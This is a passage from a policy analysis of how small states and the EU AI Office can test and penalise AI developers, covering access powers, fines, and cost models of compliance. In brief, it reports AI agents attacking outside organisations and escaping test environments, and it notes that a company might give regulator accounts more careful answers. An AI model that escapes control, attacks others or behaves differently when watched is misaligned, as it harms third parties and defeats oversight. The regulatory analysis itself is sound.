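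Staff testing a model from outside the company can't be sure which version answered, how many real customers received scam letters, or what the company's next model will do. The company may also recognise the regulator's accounts and give them more careful answers. The regulator therefore needs a legal right to documents and to the model itself, with a penalty for refusal. Inspect is useful only after the company gives access.

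The company will then dispute the test, likely with objections similar to those in the GAO case. Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products. GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where details in the attack plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. GAO could accept such criticism because it was only writing a report, but a regulator that accepted it in court might lose the case.

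The fraud result would be harder to dispute, because even the low end of its plausible range is above the threshold and the logs record exactly what the chatbot wrote. The company could still argue that the police unit's prompts were unrealistic or that some of the 27 letters would not have fooled anyone. Shared tools probably help most in this kind of dispute, because the company can install Inspect, rerun the prompts and check the scoring. The two sides can then argue about particular replies rather than software that only the regulator has seen. The regulator should keep a second set of prompts private, so it can later check whether the company has really solved the problem.

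Even an undisputed result may not be enough to justify a fine. A test shows what the chatbot did, but the law may also require proof that the company was at fault. That proof is in internal emails, earlier complaints and the company's own test results. Someone then has to write the decision and defend it if the company appeals.

| Step | How shared tools help | What a small state needs even if testing is free |
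|---|---|---|
| A duty that a test can check | Other countries' scores show what companies can achieve | A law and a limit that its courts accept |
| Access | The software works with most models once the company agrees | A legal right to documents and unreleased models |
| A test that survives a challenge | The company and foreign partners can rerun it | Staff who can explain the result to a judge |
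| A decision | Very little | A named authority, lawyers and proof of fault |
| A penalty | Several countries can demand the same repair | A fine or ban that costs more than complying |

### One office for 27 countries

The EU provides most of what the last column lists for its members when a case concerns a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to test these models and fine their developers on behalf of all 27 countries.

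*Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, lets the AI Office test a model if the company's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. The office must first consult a board of member states, and it may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

The European Commission then set detailed rules on access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what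 the testers are doing. A state that tests through ordinary customer accounts has no comparable access or control over logging.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10bn could therefore be fined up to €300m. Refusing access to a model is itself a reason for a fine. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. If the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a violation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case.

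The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally read the full file, but its employees see only an edited version. The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

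The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft with a similar ten-year maximum. A log from 2026 may therefore matter in 2036, long after the company has retired the model. Testers should store the log and the sandbox, and ask the company to preserve the exact version they tested.

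Partners abroad should read the secrecy rules before sending the Commission a confidential result. The company has no general right to see confidential material from other authorities, but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation.

### What the EU asks of a test

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, partly through tests by outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists the code's three requirements for evaluations, and the table applies them to the fraud example.

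| Quality | Question it answers | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Did the test measure what it claims to? | The scorer counts usable scam letters, not polite refusals |
| External validity | Does the result apply outside the test? | The prompts resemble what real fraudsters ask |
| Reproducibility | Can someone else get the same result? | A second team has the prompts, settings and scoring code |

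The code covers the companies' evaluations, but a company that has to meet this standard will surely expect the AI Office to meet it too. Inspect's logs make reproducibility fairly easy to show. They help much less with external validity, which depends on people who know how fraud works in a particular country. The European Commission says the AI Office has also been consulting experts on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

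About 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit, so it relies on outside help. It can draw on a scientific panel whose members are paid by the European Commission and must be independent of AI companies. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for contracts worth about €9m to help it test models for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Split equally among the member states, that would be about €330,000 each, which might employ three specialists for a year. None of the smaller states could buy tests for all these dangers with that amount.

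The AI Office, the enforcer with the strongest legal powers, also runs tests designed by others, so shared tasks are useful even to it. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of such an institute because of its role in the joint cyber exercise.

### What the AI Office has done so far

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

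The EU's AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in late August 2026, when it sent companies requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler represents AI companies that deal with the office. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

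The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked outside organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

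The office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the office was still studying the replies.

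In November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, though some press reports already call this an investigation. By early December the AI Office did not appear to have announced any formal model evaluation, fine or restriction under these powers.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. Some argue that it doesn't, because the Act applies only to models on the market and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the EU wouldn't apply the rules to tests alone, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, the EU may be unable to punish some of the most serious incidents so far, however good its evidence is.

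A fine could take years. The Commission opened an investigation into Meta under another law, the Digital Services Act, in April 2024 and did not announce preliminary findings on scams until 3 December 2026, as *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports. At that pace, an AI case opened now would reach preliminary findings in the summer of 2029. An urgent order to keep a model off the market could come much sooner, but the Commission has not yet shown that it is willing to issue one.

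### Three kinds of state

Croatia is an EU member with fewer than four million people. The AI Act applies there directly, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models on Croatia's behalf. The office also supervises products that developers build on their own models, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Croatia has to supervise most other AI systems itself, including a booking assistant that a local company sells to hospitals. But in November 2026, it was one of six members that had not named an authority to do this.

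The gap began to matter more on 2 December, when the AI Act began to ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office. Staff could often check whether an app complies just by uploading a picture of an adult who doesn't exist and seeing what the app returns. Fines can reach €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover. Victims can go directly to court, but no Croatian regulator can use these powers until the government appoints one.

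Singapore has one of the Network's most active institutes but apparently no binding law on advanced models. Its detailed Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary. Narrower laws still give it some power over companies. In September 2025 its police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta to do more against Facebook scams that impersonated government officials, with a fine of up to S$1m (about €670,000) if Meta refused. The order dealt with a narrower problem than the EU's case against Meta, but it shows that a small state can act quickly under a specific law. It is less clear whether the Act would also cover a chatbot that writes scam letters.

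Kenya has fewer options. It published a national AI strategy in 2025, but a strategy creates no duties for companies. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 could apply if a chatbot leaked personal data, though probably not if it wrote a fake message from a phone company. The law caps the regulator's fines at 5 million shillings (about €33,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. Kenya's institute can write good fraud tasks, as it did for the joint tests, but no Kenyan authority seems able to fine a developer whose model fails them.

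South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, shows what a binding law can do outside the EU, although South Korea is not a small country, with about 52 million people. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce the systems' risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The science ministry can demand documents, inspect offices and order corrections. But the highest fine is 30 million won, or about €18,000, and a developer that breaks the safety duty seems to risk a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

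| | Croatia | Singapore and Kenya | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law on advanced models | Yes, through the EU | Apparently none | Yes |
| Status at the end of 2026 | AI Office active, no national authority named in November | Voluntary guidance in Singapore, a strategy in Kenya | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| Largest relevant fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m for model developers | About €670,000 in Singapore, €33,000 in Kenya, under other laws | About €18,000 |
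| Cost that sharing removes | Nearly all testing of general-purpose models | Building software and tests from scratch | Writing tests of dangerous abilities alone |
| Obstacle that remains | No authority for local cases | No general duty for a test to enforce | A fine that large companies can ignore |

In all three columns, the remaining obstacle is one for parliament or government to resolve. Free tests would let South Korea find more violations, but would not increase what a company pays for each one.

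### What makes a company comply

Supporters of sharing argue that small states can act once they have credible, cheap evidence. Sceptics reply that a company's behaviour depends on access and market size, so cheaper tests change little for a state acting alone. A simple model shows where each side is right.

Let c be the cost of fixing the problem, P the cost of the penalty to the company, and p the chance that the regulator catches the company and imposes the penalty. The company can also leave the country and give up its profit there, B. Purely on cost, it will fix the problem if

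c < pP and c < B

Cheaper tests raise the chance of detection (p), because the regulator can test more products more often. They don't change the penalty (P) or the company's benefit from breaking the rule (B). A company facing a fine of €18,000 wouldn't spend €50,000 on a repair even if detection were certain. If the fine could be €300m, a 2% chance of paying it would be an expected loss of €6m, which would justify a repair that costs €5m.

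Market size matters when repairs are expensive. Suppose a company expects to earn €2m in a small state over the life of a model, and the repair costs €5m. If the state threatens a ban, the company will leave. If three such states threaten a ban and demand the same repair, the company stands to lose €6m and will stay. But if each state uses a different test and demands a different €5m repair, the company will leave all three. A common test makes joint pressure much more effective, which is probably the best argument for sharing.

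Many repairs cost far less than €5m. A filter that blocks requests for fake tax letters might cost €100,000, and the company would spend that to keep even a small market. The model also leaves out publicity, and a company may worry more about a working scam letter appearing on the evening news than about a fine.

Some evidence suggests that states can get results without an AI law. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both restored access within about a month, after X, the platform that offers Grok, promised stronger safeguards. Anyone with an account could have tested for the problem. But neither country is tiny. Larger governments were also putting pressure on X at the time, so the result can't be credited to the two blocks alone.

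The evidence on access supports the sceptics. Even Britain depended partly on the US government for access to new models. Companies also choose which evaluators get deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will show four private evaluators unreleased models, source code and training data. OpenAI linked the plan to its commitments under an accord with the White House, and it announced the agreements around the time California sued it over loss of control of its agents. Both sources of pressure were in OpenAI's home country, and a small state abroad can't apply similar pressure.

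The sceptics are mostly right about unreleased models and dangerous abilities, but mostly wrong about public products that are cheap to repair. A small state acting alone should choose cases of the second kind. The fraud chatbot is a good example because the regulator can test it from outside, the victims live in the country, and a filter may solve the problem.

### Where regional pooling would help

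A regional authority could overcome the problem of market size. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which includes Singapore, has more people than the EU. But its guide to AI governance is voluntary, and it has no body that can fine companies. To create one, its members would have to give up some control over enforcement, which they have rarely been willing to do.

Kenya may have a better starting point because it belongs to COMESA, a group of 21 African states. COMESA's competition commission already enforces competition and consumer rules across borders and can fine companies. If a chatbot misled consumers in several of these countries, the commission might be able to act without a new AI law, though its lawyers would first have to check whether the existing rules cover the case. The commission would also need testers, and Kenya's institute could supply the fraud tasks.

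Pooling solves only part of the access problem. The Commission has a legal right to inspect models but still learned of some incidents from the press. A common office will also spend most of its time on problems that affect many members, so it may take longer to get to problems that affect only one or a few, such as fraud in Croatian.

A small EU country can support a request for enforcement by running tests in its own language. Croatia could write 200 fraud prompts in Croatian, test the public version of a chatbot and send the logs to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Act lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when that is necessary for the authority's own work. The Commission could then demand internal documents that Croatia can't get, and seek a fine based on the company's worldwide turnover. Croatia would have to name its national authority before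 making such a request.
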